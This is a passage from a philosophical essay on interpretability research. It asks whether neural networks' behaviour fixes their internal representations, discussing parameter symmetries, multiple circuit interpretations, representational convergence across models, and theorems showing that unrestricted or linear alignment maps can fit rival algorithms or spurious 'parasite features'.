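However, the need to tolerate noise doesn't determine what individual units represent. Suppose a third version has a first matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and a second matrix that undoes the first. The sum is again 4, and the hidden states for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are again at right angles. But its first hidden unit gives 0.6 times the price of a coffee plus 0.8 times the price of a cake. Requiring tolerance to noise fixes the hidden states only up to a rotation or reflection.

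### Nonlinear networks

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extend these results to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its input-output function unchanged. Theiss and colleagues show that the symmetries they study, however complicated, affect the hidden states in only three basic ways: by adding or removing a hidden feature, duplicating one or merging its copies, or rescaling one.

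Two small networks can compute whether two bits differ while using different hidden units. In both, the hidden units pass on positive values and output 0 otherwise. In the first network, one unit computes *a* − *b*, the other computes *b* − *a*, and the output adds them. In the second, one unit computes *a* + *b*, the other computes *a* + *b* − 1, and the output subtracts twice the second from the first. Both networks give the correct output for all four pairs of bits. For the input (0.5, 0.5), though, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, so the extrapolation problem arises here as well. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on this task and found six solutions. These formed two families with different input-output functions and almost uncorrelated hidden geometries.

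Suppose we give the first network a third hidden unit that computes 100(*a* + *b*), and set its outgoing weight to 0 so that the output doesn't change. The hidden states for (1, 0) and (0, 1) were at right angles, but they are now (1, 0, 100) and (0, 1, 100), with a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Theiss and colleagues used the same method to make a network from one family look almost exactly like a network from the other. They prove that the range of possible geometries grows with the number of hidden units until it reaches limits that don't depend on what the network computes. If the test inputs are sufficiently independent of one another, a wide enough network can have a geometry that correlates almost perfectly with any other geometry, such as one measured in a brain, or with its opposite.

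A network's geometry may vary more than its contents do. Our third unit has no effect on the output, so on Shea's account it represents nothing, and the network still compares the bits as before. The difference between the two original networks seems more like a difference in content, because one has a unit that registers when only the first bit is 1, while the other has a unit that registers how many bits are 1.

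A preference for small weights can remove units that do nothing. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, all the networks with the smallest total of squared weights for a given input-output function have the same hidden geometry. Each feature counts in that geometry in proportion to how much it contributes to the output. All six solutions to the two-bit task meet the conditions. Theiss and colleagues don't claim that their symmetries include every way of computing the same function, and they leave open what happens in networks with several hidden layers.

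### How many explanations fit one network

When internal states differ in geometry, it is still unclear whether they represent different things. Méloux and colleagues studied content more directly by examining rival accounts of what each unit represents in their small network, which computes whether two bits differ. They used two strategies that researchers also apply to larger networks.

Some researchers first locate a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task by itself, and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested each candidate circuit by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that still gave all the right answers. They then tried to interpret every unit in a circuit as a logic gate by choosing which levels of its activity count as 0 and which count as 1. An interpretation was valid only if each gate gave the right value for every combination of values it received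 from earlier units. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

Researchers who begin with an algorithm look for units that carry out its intermediate steps. One way to tell whether two bits differ is to check that at least one is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Suppose we think certain units register whether at least one bit is 1. We can run the network on (0, 0), replace the activity of those units with their activity on (1, 0), and see whether the output changes to 1, as it would in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 possible algorithms for a network of this depth but tested only two on this network. Both had perfect accuracy, and the researchers found 159 ways to map them onto the network.

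These counts exclude explanations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, so the relabelling problem doesn't explain why they are so large. They are another example of the decomposition problem.

Some of the explanations may be compatible. A network can contain several circuits that would each be enough, and passing the test shows only that a circuit could do the task alone, not that the full network relies on it. But this redundancy can't explain why a single circuit has hundreds of interpretations. One reason may be that the method requires each unit to stand for 0 or 1. Suppose a unit's activity is the number of 1s in two bits. If we count activity above 0.5 as a 1, the unit is an OR gate, and if we count only activity above 1.5, it is an AND gate. It might be better to say that the unit represents the number of 1s, but the method doesn't allow that interpretation.

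When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the test. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Large models have many more units than these networks but also learn many more tasks, so we don't know whether they would have more explanations or fewer.

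Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters, since an explanation can help engineers predict and control a network even if others would work equally well. But if two explanations differ on what a unit represents, they also differ on when the unit is wrong, and their usefulness doesn't make both correct.

### Does training pick out similar solutions?

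Nobody trains a network by picking weights at random from all those that produce the same behaviour. If training always led to similar solutions, the other solutions might not matter much in practice.

The strongest theoretical support for this comes from *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025), which studies stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. This method adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. Because the batches vary, it slightly favours weights that individual examples would change only a little. Ziyin and Chuang prove that, in an idealised deep linear network, this bias selects solutions whose hidden layers all have the same geometry, up to rotation and scaling. This holds for networks of different depths and widths, even if they receive differently transformed versions of the same data. Almost all other equally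 accurate solutions lack this property. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) states the same theorem and illustrates it with two linear networks trained on transformed images of digits. The networks ended up with matching geometries in every pair of layers.

Ziyin and Chuang's proof needs special assumptions, though, including that the errors left after training don't depend on the input. They list at least six ways the result can fail, and they describe the alignment observed between real models as rather weak.

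Other training methods can preserve the differences. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained linear networks to reproduce their inputs, much like our example with two matrices. With ordinary gradient descent and no penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs of training runs had matching geometries at any finite sample size tested, because each result still depended partly on the random starting weights. With the penalty, the geometries matched reliably once the networks had at least 4,096 examples. Engineers often use such a penalty, so this partly supports the reply, but it also shows that the geometry depends on the training method as well as the task.

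Another argument is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so models must become more alike as they become more capable. Theiss and colleagues reply that models usually get bigger as their tasks get harder, and the extra units allow more solutions.

### Evidence from large models

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Some of their evidence came from comparing vision models with language models. Suppose a vision model receives 1,024 pictures and a language model receives their captions. For each picture, we list the ten other pictures with the most similar hidden states. We do the same for its caption among the other captions, then count how many items the two lists share. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap increases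 as the language models improve.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why similarity scores may be too high for larger models. Some measures give unrelated hidden states a higher score when the states have more dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck. To correct for both, they shuffled which captions went with which pictures, recalculated the best match, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled scores.

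Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA, which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the overlap between lists of neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly represent the same items as close to each other, but they find little evidence that the overall geometry converges. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

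Shi and colleagues think the larger claim is still open. They argue that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a real trend, because the score expected by chance depends on which layers a model has. When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, the trend in the corrected CKA score kept its direction in all four language model families they studied.

Even models that share some nearest neighbours don't share many. Shi and colleagues found that, with 256 pictures, a typical vision model and language model shared about 9% of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 4% by chance. With 16,384 pictures, they shared less than 1%, still well above chance. Part of this drop occurs because the test gets stricter, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are much closer together. So the models converge to some extent, but they differ too much for us to use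 one as a guide to the details of another.

### What a shared geometry leaves open

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use the disjunction problem to argue that we couldn't determine what models represent even from perfect convergence. Suppose two networks both place cows at night among the horses, and their placement of every other picture also matches. They might both represent horses and make the same mistake, or both correctly represent "horse or cow at night". We can't determine which by comparing their geometries, because the comparison measures only how closely the networks match each other.

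A language model that has never received a picture can arrange captions in a way that partly matches how a vision model arranges the pictures. This suggests that the language model's states carry information about the things people describe, and not only about superficial features of the captions. But people wrote the captions, so we can still ask, as with word embeddings, whether the states represent things or words.

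Landau and Keren think the evidence so far supports only the claim that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures, which is more modest than what Huh and colleagues conclude. To show that these structures represent reality, they argue, researchers would have to identify the vehicles, find out how they contribute to success and failure at particular tasks, and trace how later parts of the network use them. This is sensible advice, but Méloux and colleagues' results show that current methods for tracing what a network does can support several answers.

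Even networks with identical hidden states can differ in what counts as an error. Suppose two networks have the same hidden states for every picture, but engineers trained one to label horses and the other to warn drivers about large animals on the road. Both have a unit that fires for a cow at night. This firing leads the first network to label the cow "horse", which is a mistake, and the second to issue a warning, which is what that network is for.

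## Can any algorithm be mapped onto any network? The 2025 theorem and the replies

Méloux and colleagues looked for each of an algorithm's variables in particular units of a small network. Researchers who study larger networks usually allow more ways of matching variables to the network, because a trained network often spreads a variable over a whole layer. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on how variables can be matched, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task and meets a few other conditions.

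### Swapping a variable between two inputs

The 2025 theorem is about causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network works like a simpler algorithm. We can apply this test to the matching task, using an algorithm with two intermediate variables, *p* and *q*. The first, *p*, is 1 if the first two inputs match and 0 if they don't, and *q* does the same for the last two. The algorithm answers yes if *p* and *q* are equal.

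Suppose a network's hidden layer has two units, with activities 2*p* + *q* and *p* + *q*, and the output is yes when twice the first activity equals three times the second. This network always gives the right answer, but neither unit corresponds to *p* or *q* alone. The test goes like this:

1. Choose an alignment map, an invertible translation of the hidden layer into the algorithm's variables. Here, the first activity minus the second gives *p*, and twice the second minus the first gives *q*.
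2. Run the network on a base input and a source input. The base (0,1,1,1) produces activities of 1 and 1, which translate to *p* = 0 and *q* = 1. The source (0,0,0,1) produces 2 and 1, which translate to *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.
3. Replace the base's *p* with the source's, so that *p* and *q* are both 1.
4. Translate back, which gives activities of 3 and 2, and let the network finish. Its output changes from no to yes.
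5. Check this against the algorithm, which also gives yes when *p* and *q* are both 1.

If we had copied either unit's activity from the source to the base without translating, the output would have stayed at no.

The score is again interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. On a task where yes and no answers are equally common, guessing would score about 50%.

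Researchers don't know the right map for a trained network in advance, so they train the map. In distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others developed, a program makes many swaps and adjusts the map, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's predictions. The researchers then calculate the score on new swaps.

Geiger and colleagues report that this method worked on a network that had learned the matching task. They couldn't find the algorithm's variables in any sets of units, but they could after rotating the layer, which means replacing the activities with weighted sums that preserve all distances.

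### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a numbered list, even if the list never ended. All possible sentences are countable, but all the numbers between 0 and 1 are not.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same hidden state.
- Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some hidden state makes the network give it.
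- The algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild for a language model. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the usual kind of language model) with random weights almost certainly loses no information. Under the five assumptions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map that gives the right result for every swap. The theorem covers only swaps of values that come from real inputs or earlier swaps, which are the swaps researchers use in practice.

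We can illustrate the proof with the 16 rows of the matching task, numbered from 1 to 16. The map translates the hidden state for row 5 into the pair (5, 5), the one for row 6 into (6, 6), and so on. The first number is the slot for *p*, and the second carries everything else. The row number is enough to record *p* because anyone who knows the row can work out whether its first two inputs match.

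We now swap the first number between two rows. If row 5 is the base and row 6 is the source, we get (6, 5). No real input produces this pair, so we can choose which hidden state it translates back into. We work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, then pick an unused hidden state from which the network gives that answer. There are enough hidden states for all 240 mixed pairs, because if one state clearly leads to yes, so do the infinitely many states close enough to it.

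The full proof repeats this for each layer and allows an infinite list of inputs. It still works because the points on a line are uncountable, so a countable list can't use them all up.

The same method fits the network to a rival algorithm. Suppose the base is (0,1,1,1) and the source is (0,0,1,1). If the algorithm compares the first input with the second, the swap brings in a match from the source. The base's last two inputs also match, so the answer should be yes. If the algorithm compares the first input with the third, the swap brings in a mismatch, while the base's second and fourth inputs match, so the answer should be no. We build a second map that sends the same mixed pair to a hidden state that produces no. By this test, the one network implements both algorithms.

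This is very similar to what Cummins called cheating, where an interpreter does the machine's work for it. Here the map contains the answers, and the network only has to supply a hidden state that leads to each one. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. They also point out that the theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

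### What the experiments found

To find out how much of this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues compared maps of increasing complexity. The simplest used the units as they were, the next allowed only rotations and reflections, and the most complex were neural networks built so that every mapping could be reversed.

In their version of the matching task, each of the four inputs was a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained a small network on it and tested two algorithms that compare pairs of inputs, one with a variable for each pair and one with a variable for the first pair only. With linear maps, both algorithms scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the third layer no longer contained the variables. With the more complex maps, both scored close to perfect in every layer.

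The researchers then tried an untrained network with random weights. In its first layer, the most complex map scored over 80% in the best of five runs. As they trained the network, simpler maps gradually began to score well too.

They also used a language task called indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then answers with the other person's name. The researchers tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million (31M) to 410 million (410M) weights.

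| Network | Algorithm | Score with complex maps | Assumptions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained | Compares pairs | Close to 100% in every layer | Countable inputs |
| Small network, random weights | Compares pairs | Over 80% | Countable inputs; solves the task |
| Small network, trained | Copies the first input | About 50% | Countable inputs |
| Pythia, all sizes, random weights | Tracks the order of names | 100% | Solves the task |
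| Pythia 31M and 70M, trained | Tracks the order of names | Lower than with random weights | Solves the task |
| Pythia 410M, trained | Tracks the order of names | Close to 100% | None obvious |

Only the models with 160 million weights or more learned the language task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with models of every size. The 31M and 70M models had lower alignment scores after training than before. The researchers suggest that the hidden states of these small models become too similar late in training, which makes it harder to extract the necessary information with the map.

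Most of these results go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. An algorithm that solves a task can't be an abstraction of a network that fails it, because the two give different answers even before any swap. So an untrained model that scores 100% can't be implementing the algorithm. Presumably its random layers still pass on most of the information in the sentence, and the map learns to identify who gave the mango and to select a hidden state that leads to the right name.

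The algorithm that copies the first input is an exception, scoring about 50% with every kind of map. It stores the whole first input in its variable and then computes the answer directly. Further tests by Sutter and colleagues suggested that the first input could be recovered from the network's hidden states, but that their map was too small to use it. This is the only algorithm that fits Geiger and colleagues' reading of the experiments, which is that the maps were strikingly hard to find and couldn't be learned even with reversible networks.

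The theorem doesn't guarantee a perfect map for that algorithm anyway, because the task's inputs can be any numbers in a range, and there are uncountably many of those. Rounding the numbers on a computer doesn't restore the guarantee. It leaves finitely many inputs, but it also leaves finitely many hidden states, and the proof needs infinitely many.

### Putnam's argument again

Putnam claimed that any system with the right outward behaviour has every inner organisation that could produce this behaviour. The theorem reaches nearly the same conclusion about neural networks. Geiger and colleagues, unlike Sutter and colleagues, make this connection, and they consider the new result stronger. Putnam matched only the states that a system happened to go through, whereas an alignment map also gives the right result for combinations of variables that no real input would produce.

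Both arguments rely on a system that ends up in different states after different histories. Chalmers showed that Putnam's claim about inputs and outputs holds for a system with a dial and a record of its inputs. If no layer of a network loses information, every hidden state is also a record of the network's input.

To block such arguments, Chalmers required that we be able to intervene on one component at a time and get the right result for every combination. He also required each component to have its own region of the system. An alignment map drops this second requirement, since one variable can involve every unit in a layer. "Changing *p* alone" then means making any change to the layer that corresponds under the map to a change in *p* alone. So whoever chooses the map also chooses what counts as an intervention on *p*, and with no limits on the choice, the test can always succeed.

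Chalmers could also object that his rival systems would have to be absurdly large, because every region would have to store the records of all the others. The theorem avoids this by treating each unit's activity as an exact real number, which can hold a record of any length. No physical unit is that precise, so the theorem in its strict form might not apply to real networks, but the results for untrained models suggest that even a limited map can cause serious problems.

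The theorem applies only to networks that already solve the task, and it takes the meanings of their inputs and outputs as given, so it doesn't imply that rocks compute everything. But the middle claim was supposed to hold under these same conditions. The rival circuits showed that an input-output function doesn't fix the states in between, and we could hope to tell the circuits apart by intervening on them. The theorem shows that interventions can do this only if we already have some way to rule out maps.

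### Implementation relative to a class of maps

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if some map in the class divides the system into new variables that can be grouped to behave like the algorithm's variables under interventions. The theorem applies if the class contains every invertible map, but an algorithm may fail to fit the system if the class contains only rotations.

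They test this idea on the rival circuit in which one state, *d*, registers whether the first two inputs match but has no effect, because another state, *e*, computes the final answer from all four inputs. Under one translation, this circuit compares the results for the two pairs, even though we seem to have good reason to say it doesn't. The translation defines a new variable that is 1 when *d* and *e* are equal and 0 otherwise. When the last two inputs match, *d* and *e* are both 1 if the first two match and both 0 if they don't. When the last two inputs differ, *d* and *e* differ. The new variable therefore registers whether the last two inputs match, and *e* registers whether that result agrees with *d*.

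Under this translation, holding the first result at "match" requires fixing *d* at 1 and also rewiring *e* so that it reports only whether the last two inputs match, which is much more than setting a state to a value. It is also hard to say which part of the circuit would represent "the last two match". *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that a system and an algorithm can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without this showing where the system represents each of the algorithm's variables.

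Geiger and colleagues are still inclined to count such cases as implementation, because we can use the translation to control the circuit and change one variable without disturbing the others. If we only want to explain one fixed table of inputs and outputs in one device, they don't see what more we could ask for. But we usually want to predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training, and they think this goal should guide our choice of translations.

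For example, suppose a language model can tell whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers, and we think it has an inner variable for whether the price is above the lower number. If we ask about a price in Turkish lira and the same variable takes the right value, we can expect the right answer. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle changes like this. A map like the one in the proof would not help, because it has no entry for lira.

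This reply resembles Curtis-Trudel's view that a system implements an automaton only relative to a labelling scheme. It raises a similar worry about the rat, whose memory was about food before anybody wanted to predict anything. But it has the advantage that whether a map predicts correctly depends on the network, even though we choose what to predict. The harder problem is that several maps might predict equally well and still give an inner state different contents.

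Geiger and colleagues also compare the theorem with older results in which successful behaviour implies inner structure, such as Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Such results, which people usually take as evidence for representation, don't restrict the mapping between the inner structure and what it is supposed to model. The structure they guarantee could therefore be as trivial as the variables in the theorem's proof, unless we have some independent reason to prefer certain mappings.

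### Would it be enough to allow only linear maps?

Most researchers already use linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem doesn't apply to these. One reason to use only linear maps is that each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activities, so the next layer can easily use a variable that we can recover with a weighted sum. In the language task, the scores of linear maps roughly followed the 410M model's progress during training, while an eight-layer map scored close to 100% from the beginning.

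This reason doesn't justify using only linear maps, though. The next layer usually applies a nonlinear step to its weighted sums, such as replacing negative values with 0, and later layers do the same. The network may therefore still use a variable that takes two layers to recover. If we want maps that reflect what the network can do, we need to look at its later layers, which may not be linear.

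The restriction can also make us miss variables that a network uses. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the direction of a hidden state recorded which symbol appeared, while the state's size recorded the symbol's position. No rotation separates these two variables. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a large pretrained language model. But most of the research they describe assumes linear maps from the start, which weakens this as evidence that such variables don't exist.

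A more recent problem is that linear maps can also find variables a network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so it continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". They imagine adding a unit that registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections.

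Suppose this unit's activity *g* is −1 for the man and 1 for the woman. Another activity, *n*, is −1 for both sentences, and the model uses "are" only if *n* is above 0. A linear map can translate these activities into the variables *g* and *n* − *g*, which gives (−1, 0) for the man's sentence and (1, −2) for the woman's. If we put the woman's first value into the man's sentence, we get (1, 0), which translates back to *g* = 1 and *n* = 1. The model now continues with "are" because the map has used the difference in *g* to change *n*. *g* itself still has no effect on anything, though the swap makes it look as if the model has a rule that women take plural verbs.

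Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can create such a "parasite feature" whenever one direction in the hidden layer separates the inputs clearly enough and another direction controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. These theorems are more limited than the one from 2025, because both directions must already exist. But the researchers found suitable directions in real models, including a version of Pythia in which they could make the subject's gender control the verb.

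That example is fairly harmless, because nobody would propose such a rule. Their other main example is an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers, with a variable for whether to carry a one. A published benchmark had already suggested that a language model might use it. The researchers studied Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of these sums right. Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry and adding 18 + 11 doesn't, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should make the model answer 81 instead of 91. Rotations alone couldn't produce this effect reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear change to just two of the resulting numbers could.

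The researchers then removed those two dimensions from the layer. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, close to the average of 99.12% when they removed two dimensions at random. The model therefore seems not to need those particular dimensions for addition, although language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers could also link the same carry signal to changes in the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes it much less likely that they had found the model's own method of carrying.

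Researchers disagree somewhat about how to interpret such cases. When Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that a map isn't wrong just because it uses a direction that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues instead object to combining directions that are unrelated in the model's normal operation. That seems the better objection, but they admit that it is hard to define when two directions operate independently. With gender and verb number, we can rely on what we know about English. In other cases we might have to know what the directions represent before we can tell whether a map has found a real variable.

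Perhaps we could tighten the restriction further by limiting how much the linear maps can stretch a hidden state, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does. This might exclude some parasite features, because linking two directions often requires a lot of stretching. It wouldn't exclude them all, since rotations can sometimes produce them without stretching anything.

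### Should we prefer the simplest map?

We could penalize complex maps instead of banning them. The map in the theorem's proof is extremely complex because it contains a separate answer for every swap. Geiger and colleagues add that people and neural networks both tend to learn compact solutions, so a simple account of a network is more likely to match what it learned. The experiments partly support this, because simpler maps did better as training went on.

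But we would need to know how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide, and point out that researchers never settled the same question about probes. We could borrow one proposal made for probes, which would add the length of a map's description to the length of a list of its mistakes and prefer the map with the smallest total.

Suppose a simple map takes 1,000 bits to describe and gets 10% of swaps wrong, while a complex map takes 5,000 bits and gets none wrong. Listing each mistake takes another 10 bits. With 1,000 swaps, the simple map and its list of mistakes take 2,000 bits in total, compared with 5,000 for the complex map. With 10,000 swaps, the simple map's total rises to 11,000 bits, while the complex map's stays at 5,000.

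This is a problem because more evidence doesn't always lead us towards the right map. Complex maps scored 100% on untrained Pythia models, which can't do the task at all. If such a map continued to make no mistakes while a simpler one kept making some, we would eventually choose the complex map. Requiring the network to solve the task before we look for a map would exclude the untrained models, but it wouldn't help us choose between two algorithms for a task that the network does solve.

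Simplicity also depends on the language we use to describe a map. The translation that makes the rival circuit compare both pairs is very short, since it needs only one extra comparison. In a language with words for strange combinations of units, strange maps will have short descriptions too. David Lewis's suggestion that addition is more natural than quaddition has the same weakness, because it needs a reason to treat one language as the right one.

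### Testing maps on new inputs

A map that has memorised answers should fail on inputs it hasn't seen. Sutter and colleagues tested this with the language task by training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. The score was low, so the map that had done so well seems to have learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for who gives something to whom.

This is a good way to expose bad maps. If a state represents that the second person is the giver, it should do so for Juana and Kristi and also for two people whose names weren't used to fit the map. But it is hard to decide how new the inputs have to be. The maps for untrained models had also passed a test on new examples, but those examples used familiar names. Further tests could use longer sentences, other languages or stories with three people, but because of the extrapolation problem, no finite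 series of tests would cover everything.

Failing such a test doesn't always show that the map is wrong. A network might use different states for common and rare names. An accurate map of how it handles common names would then fail on rare ones, and a map that worked for both might be accurate about neither. Passing isn't conclusive either, because Sutter and colleagues tested their parasite features on inputs they had kept out of training, and the features still controlled the output.

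For this reason, Geiger and colleagues think we also need to know how a system learns. They conclude that a state's content can't depend only on its causal role, at least if we want content to explain what the system will do in new circumstances. Suppose two maps do equally well on a model, and engineers then train it on stories with three people. If only one map still works, this is evidence that it had found something the model uses and builds on. We couldn't have learned this from the original model's input-output function or from the swaps we made before the extra training.
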